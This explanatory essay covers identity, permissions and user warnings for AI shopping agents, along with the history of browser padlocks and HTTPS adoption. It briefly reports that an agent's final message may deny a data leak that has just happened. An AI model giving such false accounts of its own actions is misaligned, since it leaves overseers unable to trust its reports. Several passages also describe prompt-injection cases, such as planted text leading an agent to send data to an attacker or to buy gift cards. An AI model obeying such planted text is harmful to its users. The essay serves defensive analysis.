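Somebody still has to translate the customer's request into the token's terms. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* points out that clicks and completed forms give a clear record of what a user has authorised, whereas agents interpret loose instructions. "Get what I need for lasagne, nothing fancy" contains no price limit. If the agent's model proposes a limit of $80, the token records the model's interpretation, which becomes the customer's decision only if the customer reads and accepts it.

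Andrew Shikiar's World Economic Forum article presents OAuth as proof that limited, revocable delegation can work across the whole internet. That seems right about the technology, but OAuth's history is less encouraging for anyone who wants an open system. According to the OpenID Foundation's *How we got here*, logins built on OAuth left three or four companies vouching for users across most of the consumer web.

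### Signed payment authorisations

A grocer can use an OAuth token to confirm that a customer authorized an agent, but the bank that has to approve the payment may never see the token. Payment companies therefore want the customer to sign a permission that anyone in the transaction can check.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) records a customer's permission in a signed "mandate". In the design announced in September 2025, a customer who is present reviews and approves the finished cart, and their device signs the exact items and price. A customer who will be absent signs limits in advance, and the agent may then put together a cart within them. The private key used for signing can stay in the customer's phone, which uses it only after a fingerprint or similar check. Passkeys already work this way for logins.

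Having the customer sign the finished cart would stop the gift-card attack if the customer read the list, because the six gift cards would appear on it and no payment would be authorised without the signature. Signing limits in advance protects less, because a plain spending limit, like the one in ceLLMate's policies, also allows gift cards. A mandate for "up to $80 of food" would exclude them, provided that the grocer labels its products honestly and some program compares the labels with the mandate.

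The customer also has to see the real terms before signing. If the hijacked agent controls the screen, it can show the customer a lasagne order but have them sign a different one, so the phone or a payment app outside the agent's control should display the cart.

The FIDO Alliance, which Shikiar runs, is working on common rules. According to AgentLair (2026), a vendor's blog, a FIDO working group will define how agents authenticate and how they act for users, starting from two donated designs, Google's AP2 and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent. Verifiable Intent is a framework for recording what a customer authorised. In September, Shikiar still listed secure ways for users to authorise agents, and for merchants and banks to verify them, as work to be done.

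The next table compares what each mechanism could tell the grocer.

| Mechanism | Software | Company | Person | Permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web Bot Auth | No | Domain | No | No |
| ANS | Version the company declares | Domain, sometimes a legal entity | No | No |
| Signed A2A card | Publisher's description | Holder of the signing key | No | No |
| OAuth token with an actor | Sometimes | Usually, as the registered app | Account at the grocer | Broad or detailed, as agreed |
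| Signed payment mandate | Not necessarily | Not necessarily | Holder of the customer's key | Exact cart or advance limits |

A grocer that wanted all four answers would have to combine several of these mechanisms and check that the credentials belong together, because a valid mandate from one customer is no use if it arrives with another customer's token. The mechanisms don't do this automatically. Meunier and Major describe a request that carries two signatures, one from a user's agent and one from a remote browser that the agent is using. The second signature can cover the first, which proves that the browser forwarded a request the agent had signed, but not that the agent authorised the browser to act for it.

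### Knowing who is at the door

*Intent, Not Identity* (Reyzelman, 2026) objects that the identity layer now being built for agents "will tell you who's knocking" but not whether to grant the agent access.

The designers largely agree with the objection. According to the Agent Name Service (ANS) website, ANS establishes identity, and applications still decide what another party may do. Meunier and Major leave the same decision to each site. Their reply is, in effect, that identity is still useful. A grocer that can recognise a returning agent can limit how many requests the agent makes, give it access to an ordering service, or block it after a bad experience.

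Blocking works only against companies that care about their reputations. An operator with a poor record can drop one domain and register another. Meunier and Major don't try to prevent this, since they designed the protocol for honest agents that want sites to recognise them. It is therefore safer for sites to grant access because an operator has a long good record than because it has no bad one. Most web requests are unsigned, and a missing signature doesn't show whether the sender is a person or a program.

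The Web Bot Auth draft allows an agent to state its purpose in a signed header. The signature would prove that the agent made the statement, but a dishonest agent could sign a false one.

An honest company's agent can also be misled. In Roesner and Kohlbrenner's controlled test in early 2026, the user asked ChatGPT Atlas only for a summary, but planted text led it to send another site's data to an attacker's server. If Atlas had signed its requests, the signatures would still have been valid, because the attack didn't require stealing its key.

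Identity would have helped only afterwards, by showing which company's agent had sent the data. Permissions can prevent some misuse, since an agent whose token only allows it to read one page cannot use that token to submit a form elsewhere. But this limit works only on sites that check the token, and an attacker's server will accept any request. The browser itself has to block requests to that server, with rules like those that confine an agent to certain sites.

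The grocer should decide how much evidence to require based on what the agent is trying to do. A signature from a known company might be enough to let it search the catalogue. An order should also require the customer's permission, and an unusual order, such as six gift cards sent to a new address, might justify asking the customer directly, even if the agent's credentials are good.

### What an agent's identity reveals about its user

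Flanagan worries mainly about the people who use agents. Someone may use an agent because of a disability, or to manage an illness, find cheaper housing or look for new work without a current client finding out. Websites already track people as they browse, but an agent's requests can reveal more than a list of pages. Flanagan argues that knowing someone looked at several airlines is very different from knowing they needed a flight that suited a medical condition, cost less than a certain amount and got them to a job interview their employer didn't know about.

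The greatest danger is correlation. If an agent uses the same identifier with a pharmacy, a landlord and a grocer, those businesses or a data broker could combine their records into a profile of the agent's user.

Web Bot Auth avoids this if a company uses one key for all its customers. Meunier and Major warn that a key tied to a particular person exposes that person to tracking, and suggest keys that represent a company or a role. The grocer then learns that the caller is shopper.example, a service that thousands of other customers also use. People who run their own agents don't get this protection. In one of the draft's examples, an agent has the address agent.alice.example, so every site it visited could recognise Alice.

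This gives large companies' customers more privacy than it gives people who run their own software, an awkward result for an open standard. A grocer also can't use a shared key to tell one customer's misbehaving copy of the agent from the others, so blocking the key blocks every customer's copy.

Permissions are harder to keep private because they concern a particular person. Flanagan argues that a service can often check an agent's authority without knowing who granted it. An airline that receives a signed permission to spend $300 needs to know that the permission is genuine and that the payment will arrive. It needs the passenger's name to issue the ticket, but not to quote a price. The permission could also contain a different customer number for each business, so the airline and the pharmacy could not match their records by number.

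That conflicts somewhat with Shikiar's requirement that every action trace back to a real person. Flanagan also sees a reason to keep records, since someone has to bear the cost when an agent exceeds its budget or buys something its user had forbidden. The two aims can coexist if tracing an action to a person requires a deliberate step. The grocer could keep a signed permission with a customer number that means nothing elsewhere, and the company that issued the number could identify the customer only in a dispute. The customer would then rely on that company to keep its list matching numbers to customers private, and on the law to limit who can demand it.

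## Padlocks, warnings and permission prompts: what users notice

A grocer's server can check the signature on every request, but the customer can rely only on what appears on the screen. Browser makers spent almost three decades learning how people respond to padlocks and warnings. Agent developers now count on the same people to follow a log of the agent's steps and refuse purchases they don't want.

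### From padlock to settings icon

When a padlock replaced Netscape's key in the 1990s, few sites used encryption, so a symbol for it was informative. Internet Explorer at one point displayed an alert when a connection used HTTPS. Google's Chrome team, quoted by Chrome Unboxed, compares that alert to the "Everything's Okay" alarm in *The Simpsons*.

The padlock became less informative as encryption spread, because fraudsters could get valid certificates for their own domains as easily as anyone else. The security firm PhishLabs found that 49 percent of phishing sites, which imitate real sites to steal passwords, displayed a padlock in the third quarter of 2018, as Thubron reports in *Half of all phishing sites display the padlock*. PhishLabs had also run a survey in which more than 80 percent of respondents thought the green lock meant that a site was legitimate or secure, according to TechRadar's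 *Phishing sites trick users with fake HTTPS padlock*. In 2019 the FBI advised the public not to trust a site just because it had a lock icon, according to iTnews' *Chrome to drop lock icon showing HTTPS status*.

Three Google researchers, von Zezschwitz, Chen and Stark, measured users' understanding of the padlock more carefully in *It builds trust with the customers*, a survey of 1,880 Chrome users in the United States. Respondents could choose several meanings. About three-quarters chose "the website is secure", and half thought it was safe to enter data on the site. Only 11 percent chose just the correct answer, that the connection is secure.

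The 11 percent is a strict count, since it excludes another 59 percent who expected a secure connection along with other protections. But a phishing site lacks those other protections. Von Zezschwitz and colleagues also cite a 2019 experiment in which more people clicked on phishing links, or typed passwords into phishing sites, when the browser showed signs of HTTPS.

In the survey, respondents also looked at a picture of an unfamiliar online shop and said whether they would continue with an order. With the padlock, 74 percent said they would, compared with 53 percent when a neutral settings icon replaced it and 50 percent when there was no icon. Among people who mentioned that the padlock was missing altogether, only 17 percent would continue. Most of them changed their minds after seeing a panel that described the connection as secure. Honest shops could therefore lose some customers if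 browsers removed the padlock, at least until people got used to it.

Google announced on the Chromium Blog on May 2, 2023, that Chrome would drop the lock icon. Vumetric's *Google Chrome will lose the “lock” icon for HTTPS-secured sites* (2023) quotes the main reason, that misunderstanding of the icon "is not harmless" because nearly all phishing sites use HTTPS. A settings icon was due to replace the lock on desktop computers and Android in Chrome 117 that September. Google planned to show no icon on iPhones, where tapping the lock did nothing. Chrome would still flag insecure connections, according to TechSpot (2023).

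### Signing in without the signs

A survey makes people think about trust, which they may not do while paying a bill. Researchers had already observed people's actual behavior and found that a missing padlock mattered much less than the survey answers suggest.

In 2006, Rachna Dhamija and colleagues asked 22 people to tell phishing sites from real ones. Only about a third referred to the padlock when deciding. *Rethinking Connection Security Indicators*, by Felt, Reeder and colleagues, reports that some thought a lock was more important inside the page than in the browser's own frame. But anyone can put a picture of a lock on a page. The last site triggered a certificate warning, and 15 of the 22 quickly clicked through it without reading. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) reports that only one could later recall what it said. The participants knew they were supposed to look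 for signs of fraud, so the results probably overstate how careful they normally are.

Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues (2007), in *The Emperor’s New Security Indicators*, brought 67 customers of one bank into classrooms at Harvard to do routine banking online. Of these, 28 used their own accounts. The others played the part of a doctor with a test account, and about half of the role players read that the doctor cared about password security. Over three successive logins, the researchers made the bank's site look more and more suspicious:

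1. They removed the lock and the "https" from the browser. All 63 people whose behaviour they could verify entered their passwords anyway.
2. They removed a picture that each customer had chosen so as to recognise the real site, and put up a notice about "maintanance", misspelled. Of 60 people, 58 entered their passwords, including 23 of the 25 who were using their own accounts.
3. They replaced the login page with a full-page warning from Internet Explorer 7 that advised against continuing. Of 57 people, 30 went past it and signed in.

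Participants who used their own accounts, and so had something to lose, were less likely to continue past the warning page. Of these, 36 percent did so, compared with 63 percent of the role players. Telling participants to care about security made no detectable difference.

Most participants were students, and three candidates had refused to take part because of privacy concerns, so the sample may underrepresent more cautious customers. Everyone saw the clues in the same order, so the study can't show exactly how much more effective a warning is than a missing lock. Still, nobody reacted to the missing lock, and a sign protects people only if they notice when it isn't there. One participant ignored a correct warning page because the familiar picture had reassured them.

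### Company names and paid seals

An extended validation certificate names a company whose legal identity the certificate authority has checked. Browsers used to display that name and a country code next to the address, such as "PayPal, Inc. [US]". In theory, a customer on a fake PayPal site would notice that the name was missing.

Google tested this in January 2019 by hiding company names from 1 percent of Chrome users for two weeks and comparing them with another 1 percent who still saw the names. Thompson, Shelton and colleagues (2019) found in *The Web's Identity Crisis* that the two groups behaved almost identically. People without the names submitted forms on 43.49 percent of page visits, against 43.45 percent for the comparison group. They were just as willing to let Chrome fill in their card details, and they didn't leave pages more often. The only clear change was that they opened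 Chrome's site information panel less, possibly because the long company name had attracted accidental clicks.

The experiment had millions of browsers in each group, so it should have detected any sizeable effect on everyday behaviour. But it tested real sites at their correct addresses, so it shows how people would react to a near-perfect copy. A missing name might still make someone look more closely at a site that already seemed odd.

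The names could also mislead, because a fraudster can register a company with a famous name in another country and get a certificate for it. Thompson and colleagues showed 1,242 people in the United States and Britain a login page for PayPal or the bank HSBC, some with the wrong country code. The wrong codes didn't significantly change how comfortable people felt about logging in. One respondent who saw a Mexican code beside PayPal's name had never noticed it before, but decided that "it seems legit". In another survey, people saw a Google login page at accounts.google.com.amp.tinyurl.com, and none of the formats meant to make the address more prominent made them significantly warier. Later in 2019, Chrome moved company names out of the address bar.

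Some sites also display trust seals, badges they buy from a private certifier to show that they treat customers or their data well. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, Benjamin Edelman used independent data on site safety to compare sites with and without a seal from TRUSTe, the best-known certifier. Sites with the seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy.

The difference comes from which shops apply, not from the seal making them dishonest. Shops with doubtful practices gain much more from a badge than shops that customers already trust, so they will be overrepresented among a certifier's customers if it takes a fee and rejects few applicants. Edelman found that BBBOnline, a competing program with somewhat stricter requirements, did not have this problem. A seal is informative only if dishonest applicants would fail the test or find it too expensive to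 pass.

### Warnings that people obeyed

By 2013 many security researchers had concluded that users ignore security warnings. Akhawe and Felt tested this outside the laboratory with data on more than 25 million warnings shown to Chrome and Firefox users who shared their usage data. They counted how often users clicked through, dismissing the warning and continuing to the site.

| Type of warning | Firefox users who clicked through | Chrome users who clicked through |
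|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate problem | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Most people obeyed five of the six warnings. These were full pages that blocked the site, unlike a padlock, which people have to remember to look for. The malware and phishing warnings were also almost always right. Certificate warnings often appeared because an honest site had set up its server incorrectly, and browsers usually couldn't tell such a mistake from an attack.

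Part of the gap between the two browsers' click-through rates for certificate warnings comes from how often the warnings appeared. Firefox could remember a user's decision to trust a site, while Chrome showed the warning again on every visit. If someone left one suspicious site after a warning but visited another nine times, the click-through rate would be 50 percent in Firefox and 90 percent in Chrome. Chrome also did not let users bypass the warning on some important sites, such as PayPal, where they would probably have been more careful.

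People may also have stopped reading Chrome's warnings because they saw them so often. Users clicked through the most common certificate error faster and more often than the warning for an expired certificate (81.8 percent of the time, compared with 57.4 percent). Nearly half of those who clicked through a certificate warning did so within 1.5 seconds. Akhawe and Felt interpret this as warning fatigue and recommend showing fewer warnings.

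Google then redesigned Chrome's certificate warning. In *Improving SSL Warnings*, Felt, Ainslie and colleagues describe a 2014 version that avoided technical terms and offered a bright blue button back to safety and a plain grey link to continue. The share of warnings that users obeyed rose from 37 to 62 percent, mainly because the new design made the safe choice the easier one. The researchers had also hoped that people would understand the danger, but comprehension stayed low.

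### From marking safety to deciding for the user

If few people notice a missing sign of safety, a browser can mark danger instead, but icons alone do this badly. In 2015, Felt and colleagues asked 1,329 people about the icon they had just seen in Chrome's address bar. Nearly everyone connected the green lock with security. The icon for an unencrypted page was a blank sheet of paper. Only 21 percent said it meant the page was not secure, and some thought it was the site's logo. Nine in ten respondents were men, and many came from technology websites, so the general public probably understood even less.

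A later test of eight shapes in five colours produced no clear winner. Wording made more difference. When a mock address bar paired a black circle with "http", 40 percent of respondents said they would feel "not at all safe", compared with 58 percent when the text was "Not secure".

Chrome later put a "Not secure" label on unencrypted sites. PhishLabs' technology chief, John LaCour, partly blamed the label for the growing number of phishing sites with padlocks, TechRadar reports. A phisher could avoid the label by getting a free certificate, which also gave the site a padlock. Since 2026, Chrome has by default warned people before they open an unencrypted public site.

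Browsers can also take the decision away from the user. In 2013, if a well-known site loaded an advertisement from a malicious domain, Chrome displayed a warning that many visitors wouldn't believe because they trusted the site. Firefox silently blocked the advertisement and displayed the rest of the page. But Chrome made a fifth of its certificate warnings impossible to bypass, compared with 1 percent in Firefox. If the browser is wrong, such a warning locks people out of an honest site, so browser makers can remove the choice only where false alarms are rare.

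### Logs, take-over buttons and badges

Browsers have also used people's clicks as evidence of what those people want. A page normally can't open a pop-up window unless the user has clicked on something, and it needs the user's permission to turn on the camera. Iqbal points out that these checks assume a person performs each action and sees each page, which isn't true when an agent does the browsing.

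Agent developers have tried to involve the user again. Chrome's agent keeps a work log and asks the user before it signs in or pays. Like the padlock, the log helps only people who choose to look at it, and someone who has delegated their shopping has little reason to. The log also needs to come from software that records what happened, rather than from the model's own account, because Shahriar and colleagues found that an agent's final message may deny a leak that has just happened.

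A take-over button can be more useful, depending on who has to act first. If the user must notice a problem and press it, it protects only people who are watching. In Google's own example, the agent acts first. As Parker describes it, the agent finds a T-shirt and adds it to the cart, then stops at the payment page and asks the user to complete the final step. The user then sees the shop's real checkout page, with the items and the total, not just the agent's summary.

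Confirmation prompts fail if the agent doesn't recognise that it should ask. Iqbal recounts a test in which researchers sent Perplexity's Comet to a fake Walmart store to buy an Apple Watch. Sometimes it entered the user's stored address and card details and paid within seconds, without asking the user to confirm. A fixed rule in the browser, such as Chrome's list of sensitive sites, is more dependable here than a model's judgement.

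Customers would probably misread a "verified agent" badge as they misread the padlock. The grocer's software might be able to confirm that an agent comes from shopper.example, and a badge could report this accurately, but customers would probably take it to mean that the agent is honest and competent. The Agent Name Service's levels of checking, Bronze, Silver and Gold, would be especially easy to misread if anyone displayed them to customers, because "Gold" describes how thoroughly software has checked an agent's records, not how the agent behaves. And if companies could buy a badge without passing a demanding test, Edelman's result suggests that the least trustworthy companies would be the most eager to have one.

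### How people answer an agent's requests

The best data on approvals come from coding agents, which have asked people for permission far more often than shopping agents have. Claude Code originally asked before it changed a file or ran a command. Users approve 97 percent of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

That number alone doesn't show carelessness, since most of the commands are presumably harmless and a careful person would approve them too. Users' settings are more revealing. By June 2026, about half the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

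Anthropic also ran a controlled study in which an outside firm paid 1,053 professional testers to work with the agent in a practice environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

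The same commands also went to auto mode, in which a second model decides whether the agent may go ahead. Auto mode blocked 937 of them, or 89.0 percent. People caught only 6 that it had missed. Requiring both a person and auto mode to approve each command would have raised the share blocked to 89.6 percent, but people would still have been interrupted to review the commands.

Anthropic published the study to justify making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the result. The testers were also working in a practice environment, with none of their own files at risk, which may have made them more willing to approve commands. Schechter and colleagues found that role players continued past a warning almost twice as often as people using their own bank accounts. Even if real users refused twice as often as Anthropic's testers, they would still approve almost three-quarters of the dangerous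 commands.

Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans in August 2026. Like browser makers before it, Anthropic has moved from asking users to deciding for them. But auto mode relies on a model that is less reliable than a browser's list of malware sites, which is almost always right. In the study, auto mode missed 11 percent of the dangerous commands. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

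### Can rare, specific questions work?

Several designs for isolating websites prompt the user whenever their rules can't settle a case. SOPGuard shows a pop-up when text crosses between sites, and INTACT asks for consent before the agent uses a third party's button. But people use agents to avoid supervising tasks this closely. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* says that with frequent approval requests, "you can't kick off a large task and walk away".

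Iqbal accepts that asking users about every step would defeat an agent's purpose, so INTACT asks only about the riskiest ones. The protection this gives depends heavily on how often users refuse. In the main experiment, 12.8 percent of attacks could reach a consent request. Up to 11 percent of all attacks would still succeed if users refused as rarely as Anthropic's testers did, compared with about 1 percent if they refused as often as Firefox users turned back from phishing warnings in 2013.

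The lower figure is probably too optimistic. Firefox displayed phishing warnings for sites on a list of known phishing sites, so people who obeyed them were nearly always right. INTACT requests consent when a third party has written or changed part of a page, which is usually harmless and often means a cookie dialog. Someone who approves every request will also be right almost every time, and so will learn to keep approving.

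Making the requests rarer would help with fatigue, but the testers' results suggest that it wouldn't be enough. Even early in a session, they approved about five out of six dangerous commands. However, commands can be hard to read, and the testers may not have cared much what the commands did. A shopper who wants to make lasagne could more easily judge "Buy six gift cards for $300 and send them to an address you haven't used before?" than a command or a pop-up about moving text from recipes.example to groceries.example, because the question describes what will happen in terms the shopper can compare with what they wanted.

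Some evidence supports naming the specific problem in a warning. In 2013, Chrome's certificate warning named the particular error in its main text, and people's decisions varied with the error. Firefox put the same information in a second dialog, where it had hardly any effect. Users clicked for further explanation on fewer than 2 percent of Chrome's certificate warnings, so anything important has to be in the prompt itself.

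Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users reject 39 percent of the agent's plans for whole tasks, compared with 3 percent of single commands. This suggests that they read the plans, but it doesn't prove that they would spot an attack, because they may simply want a different plan. A shopping agent could ask once at the start which shops it may use and how much it may spend, and once more at the checkout. The browser would then have to enforce the answers, because the user's approval of a plan can't stop the agent from departing from it after reading the gift-card comment.

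Evidence from coding sessions cannot settle how well shoppers would handle such questions. A good test would have people use their own accounts, as Schechter and colleagues did, and include a planted purchase that the researchers could safely cancel. It would also have to run for weeks, because the main danger is that a customer who has approved forty correct grocery orders will approve the next one without checking it.

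## How encrypted connections became the norm on the web

Netscape released SSL in 1995, but twenty years later most web pages were still sent unencrypted. By the time Google dropped Chrome's padlock in 2023, almost every page Chrome users opened came over an encrypted connection. Andrew Shikiar credits SSL/TLS with making online shopping possible and wants open standards to do the same for agents, but openness explains less of the web's move to encryption than his argument requires.

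### A protocol for card payments

Netscape needed a safe way for people to type card numbers into its browser. Columbia University's *TLS*, a set of lecture slides, argues that the best solution, in a strong sense, would have been for customers to sign their purchases digitally. The signature could have covered the items bought and given the shop solid evidence in a dispute. But somebody would have had to link each customer's certificate to a card, and Netscape wasn't a bank. Merchants also had no system for collecting money on a digital signature. Netscape encrypted the connection instead, so shops could keep processing card numbers as before. Google's and Mastercard's payment designs for agents return to the idea of recording what the customer authorised, this time with payment companies taking part.

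SSL had a rival with stronger backing in SET, a payment standard that Netscape, Microsoft, IBM, Visa and Mastercard were jointly developing. Fox (2002) writes in *Internet TAO* that SSL "decisively derailed" SET. Fox, who worked at Microsoft, gives four reasons: SSL was straightforward, Netscape led the market, anyone would be free to implement the specification, and nobody wanted to wait any longer for online commerce.

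In March 1995, a month after SSL 2.0 appeared, Treuhaft told the IETF that Netscape would submit the protocol for standardisation without royalties or other restrictions (*Re: SSL Protocol and the IETF*, 1995). Microsoft meanwhile built its own variant, called PCT, and the two companies eventually agreed to let the IETF take over.

The IETF changed very little when it turned Netscape's SSL 3.0 into TLS 1.0. The IETF's *TLS WG Minutes* (1996) describe the draft of TLS 1.0 as essentially the same document as SSL 3.0. *The TLS Protocol Version 1.0* (Dierks and Allen, 1999), the standard published in January 1999, states that it was based on SSL 3.0. SSL 3.0 was widely used, but the IETF had never formally published it, according to the foreword to *The SSL Protocol Version 3.0* (Freier, Karlton and Kocher, 2011), a draft that put the old specification on record.

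### From the checkout to nearly every page

At first, sites used HTTPS mainly to protect payments and logins. In 2015 it carried only about 30 to 45 percent of page loads in Chrome, according to *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025). The share had reached 95 to 99 percent by around 2020 and has hardly changed since.

Those figures describe the pages people viewed, not how many websites offered encryption. A few big sites account for a large share of browsing, so their decisions strongly affect the figures. In *Measuring HTTPS Adoption on the Web*, Felt, Barnes and colleagues measured adoption in several ways in February 2017, partway through the rise, and got very different results.

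| What they counted, February 2017 | Share using HTTPS |
|---|---|
| Page loads in Chrome on Windows, United States | 63% |
| Page loads in Chrome on Windows, Japan | 36% |
| Google's list of 100 top sites (excluding its own), HTTPS by default | 44% |
| About a million active sites, HTTPS available | 40% |
| About a million active sites, HTTPS by default | 10% |

Even the way people use tabs affects the share of page loads that use HTTPS. In an example from Felt and colleagues, one person runs an encrypted Google search and opens nine unencrypted results in new tabs, so the share is 10 percent. Another person views the same results in one tab and presses the Back button after each, which reloads Google every time and raises the share to 50 percent.

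Much of what remains unencrypted today, such as the settings page of a home router, is on private networks. Thompson and colleagues explain that countless routers share the address 192.168.0.1, so no certificate authority can establish who owns it. Excluding private addresses raises the HTTPS share from 84 percent to nearly 97 percent on Linux, and from 95 to 98 percent on Windows. Many of the remaining unencrypted connections to public sites last only a moment, because the site immediately redirects the visitor to an encrypted address. An attacker on the network can still exploit that moment, which is too short for Chrome to display its "Not secure" label.

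Chrome's "Always Use Secure Connections" setting, optional since 2022, tries HTTPS and warns the user before opening a public site that doesn't support it. The user can continue anyway, and Chrome doesn't repeat the warning for unencrypted sites the user visits regularly. When Google made the setting the default for a small percentage of users, the median user saw fewer than one warning a week, and 95 percent saw fewer than three. In *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections*, DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues (2026) announced on October 21 that the warning was on by default for everyone. In 2015, when most page loads were unencrypted, the same policy would have interrupted people constantly.

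### Public scares

Several pressures on websites to encrypt connections coincided in the 2010s, so their effects are hard to separate. The evidence is strongest for the effects of certificate prices, hosting companies and the US government's mandate. For the other pressures, the evidence is little more than timing and the judgement of people who were involved.

In October 2010 the programmer Eric Butler released Firesheep, an add-on for Firefox. Many sites then encrypted only the login page, so the cookie that identified a logged-in user crossed the network in readable form. On an open wireless network, Firesheep listed people nearby who were using sites such as Facebook and let its user take over their sessions with a click. Three months later, Facebook began offering HTTPS throughout its site as an option. The timing suggests that Firesheep influenced the change, but Google had already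 made HTTPS the default for Gmail in January 2010.

Edward Snowden's disclosures about mass surveillance began in June 2013. The IETF responded by declaring pervasive monitoring a technical attack that protocols should resist where possible. Felt and colleagues write that industry-wide efforts to promote HTTPS arose after tampering and surveillance came to public attention. Nobody appears to have isolated the disclosures' effect, and at least one major effort was already under way. The founders of Let's Encrypt had started work in 2012 and joined forces in May 2013.

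### Free certificates

Until 2015, small sites had good reasons not to use HTTPS. Aas, Barnes and colleagues found in *Let's Encrypt* that the five largest certificate authorities charged an average of $178 a year for a single-domain certificate. The administrator also had to generate keys, prove control of the domain and configure the server, which could take more than an hour even if the authority issued the certificate immediately. This work had to be repeated about a year later, and owners of roughly a fifth of trusted certificates missed the renewal date.

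Let's Encrypt, a certificate authority run by a nonprofit, opened to the public in December 2015. Its certificates are free, and software on the website's server requests, installs and renews them without human help. Aas and colleagues, who built it, argue that an authority can afford to give away millions of certificates only if no employee handles them, and that a hosting company can automate certificates for all its customers much more easily if it doesn't have to pay for each one. By January 2019 Let's Encrypt had issued 538 million certificates. Sponsors funded the nonprofit's spending, which was about $3 million in 2018.

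Aas and colleagues followed 141,000 sites that stayed among the million most popular. The number without TLS fell from 62,142 in September 2015 to 20,362 in January 2019, while the number using Let's Encrypt grew from zero to 30,229. They conclude that Let's Encrypt significantly increased HTTPS use. That seems right, but its contribution was smaller than the certificate counts suggest, because three-quarters of the long-established popular sites using it by 2019 had previously had a certificate from another authority. Comodo, which charged for most of its certificates, also nearly doubled its share of the 141,000 sites.

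Let's Encrypt can't explain most of the rise in encrypted page loads. In 2019 its certificates secured only 3.6 percent of new encrypted connections in a test version of Firefox, because the busiest sites bought theirs elsewhere. It mainly brought encryption to the many sites that few people visit.

### Hosting companies

Most owners of small sites never configure a server, since a hosting company does it for them, and hosting companies had little reason to add HTTPS. *How to bring HTTPS to the masses?* (Aertsen, 2016) lists the cost of certificates, the staff time, and the risk that a forgotten renewal would show a customer's visitors a frightening warning. A company could also make more money by reserving HTTPS for its expensive plans.

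Once certificates were free and automatic, a hosting company could switch thousands of sites to encrypted connections with a single decision. Aertsen attributes 68 percent of Let's Encrypt's first-year growth to hosting companies, with three companies accounting for 47 percent. By 2019, around 200 hosts had built Let's Encrypt into their services.

Mirian, Thompson and colleagues (2018), in *HTTPS Adoption in the Longtail*, looked for characteristics associated with HTTPS support among a million sites in August 2017. A site's age was barely associated with it, and neither was its server software, even where a free tool could install certificates with one command. The choice of host was much more strongly associated. Outside the 10,000 most popular sites, 80.6 percent of sites on Cloudflare supported HTTPS, which Cloudflare turned on automatically at no charge. Support was 23.8 percent at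 GoDaddy, which charged extra for HTTPS on several plans, and 25.4 percent among sites that ran their own servers.

These are correlations, and site owners who wanted encryption may have chosen Cloudflare for that reason. OVH doesn't fit the pattern well. It also switched HTTPS on automatically, yet only 49.2 percent of its less popular sites supported it, about the same as at Linode, where customers had to set it up themselves. Mirian and colleagues tested OVH by opening one new account in France, so its older customers may not have had the automatic version. They calculated that if the 20 biggest hosts moved all their customers to HTTPS, support among less popular sites would reach 69 percent.

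### A government deadline

In June 2015 the White House ordered federal agencies to use HTTPS on all their public websites. The order also required HSTS, a setting that makes browsers connect to a site only over HTTPS and prevents users from clicking through certificate warnings. 18F, a technology team within the US government, tracked about 1,000 federal domains. The share with HSTS rose from 2 percent before the order to 43 percent about 18 months later, with a sharp increase in December 2016 as the deadline arrived.

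This is stronger evidence than timing alone because it includes a comparison group. In October 2016, only about 3 percent of the million most popular sites used HSTS, roughly the government's starting share. 18F had helped agencies comply, so it was assessing a programme it had worked on. The order also came with published progress reports and technical assistance, whose effects can't be separated from the order's. But a jump just before the deadline is hard to explain without the order. The order had little direct effect on the web as a whole because it covered only the government's own sites.

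### Search ranking, new features and labels

Google announced in 2014 that its search engine would slightly favour HTTPS sites, calling this "a very lightweight signal". Felt and colleagues say only that "in theory" this preference encourages sites that care about their ranking to switch. Site owners might have switched for the small advantage, or because they imagined a larger one, but no one has reliably measured either effect.

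Browser makers also reserved some new features for encrypted pages, such as the service worker, a script that can keep a site working offline. The number of Google's 100 top sites that used HTTPS by default nearly doubled in the year to February 2017. Felt and colleagues attribute this to public demand and to sites wanting such features. They didn't survey the sites or compare those that needed the features with those that didn't, so their explanation is an informed opinion from people who worked on browsers.

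The "Not secure" label came too late to explain the first part of the rise. Chrome and Firefox began warning about password and card fields on unencrypted pages in early 2017, when most desktop browsing already used HTTPS. Chrome extended the label to all unencrypted pages in July 2018. Sites may have switched in advance because Google had announced its plans, and the label probably helped persuade stragglers. As adoption grew, browser makers could also be stricter with the remaining sites. Emily Schechter (2017), in *Inside "MOAR TLS"*, a talk about Google's campaign for HTTPS, asked why labelling HTTP as "not secure" had taken years. DeBlasio and colleagues explain much of the delay. While unencrypted traffic was still common, they argue, a label was the strongest warning a browser could give without spoiling people's browsing.

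### What successful protocols have in common

In 2008 the Internet Architecture Board, a committee that advises the IETF, published *What Makes for a Successful Protocol?* (RFC 5218), a study of why some protocols spread and others don't. In it, Thaler and Aboba (2008) call a protocol successful if it meets its original goals and many people deploy it, and wildly successful if it far outgrows its intended purpose or scale.

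Eight case studies suggest that two factors matter most to a protocol's initial success. The protocol has to meet a real need, with benefits that exceed the costs, preferably for each organisation that has to change something. It also has to be incrementally deployable, meaning that early adopters gain something even if the rest of the internet does nothing. Open specifications and free code become important when competing proposals are about equal on both factors. Good technical design has little influence at this stage. Security also matters little, because attackers take little interest in a protocol that few people use.

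WEP, the first encryption for wireless networks, became widely used even though its cryptography was poor and part of it was proprietary, because the owner of a network could turn it on without asking anyone and there was no alternative. Multicast, a method of sending one stream to many receivers across the internet, had an efficient design and an open specification. It failed because every router along the path had to support it, and the companies that owned the routers weren't the ones that benefited most.

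Thaler and Aboba chose their cases to illustrate the factors, so the study is closer to an experienced engineer's checklist than to a statistical test. Neither TLS nor the same-origin policy is among the eight cases, so the checklist can be fairly tested on both.

| Factor | TLS | Same-origin policy |
|---|---|---|
| Real need, benefits above costs | Yes for shops, doubtful for most other sites before 2015 | Yes, once pages from strangers could run scripts |
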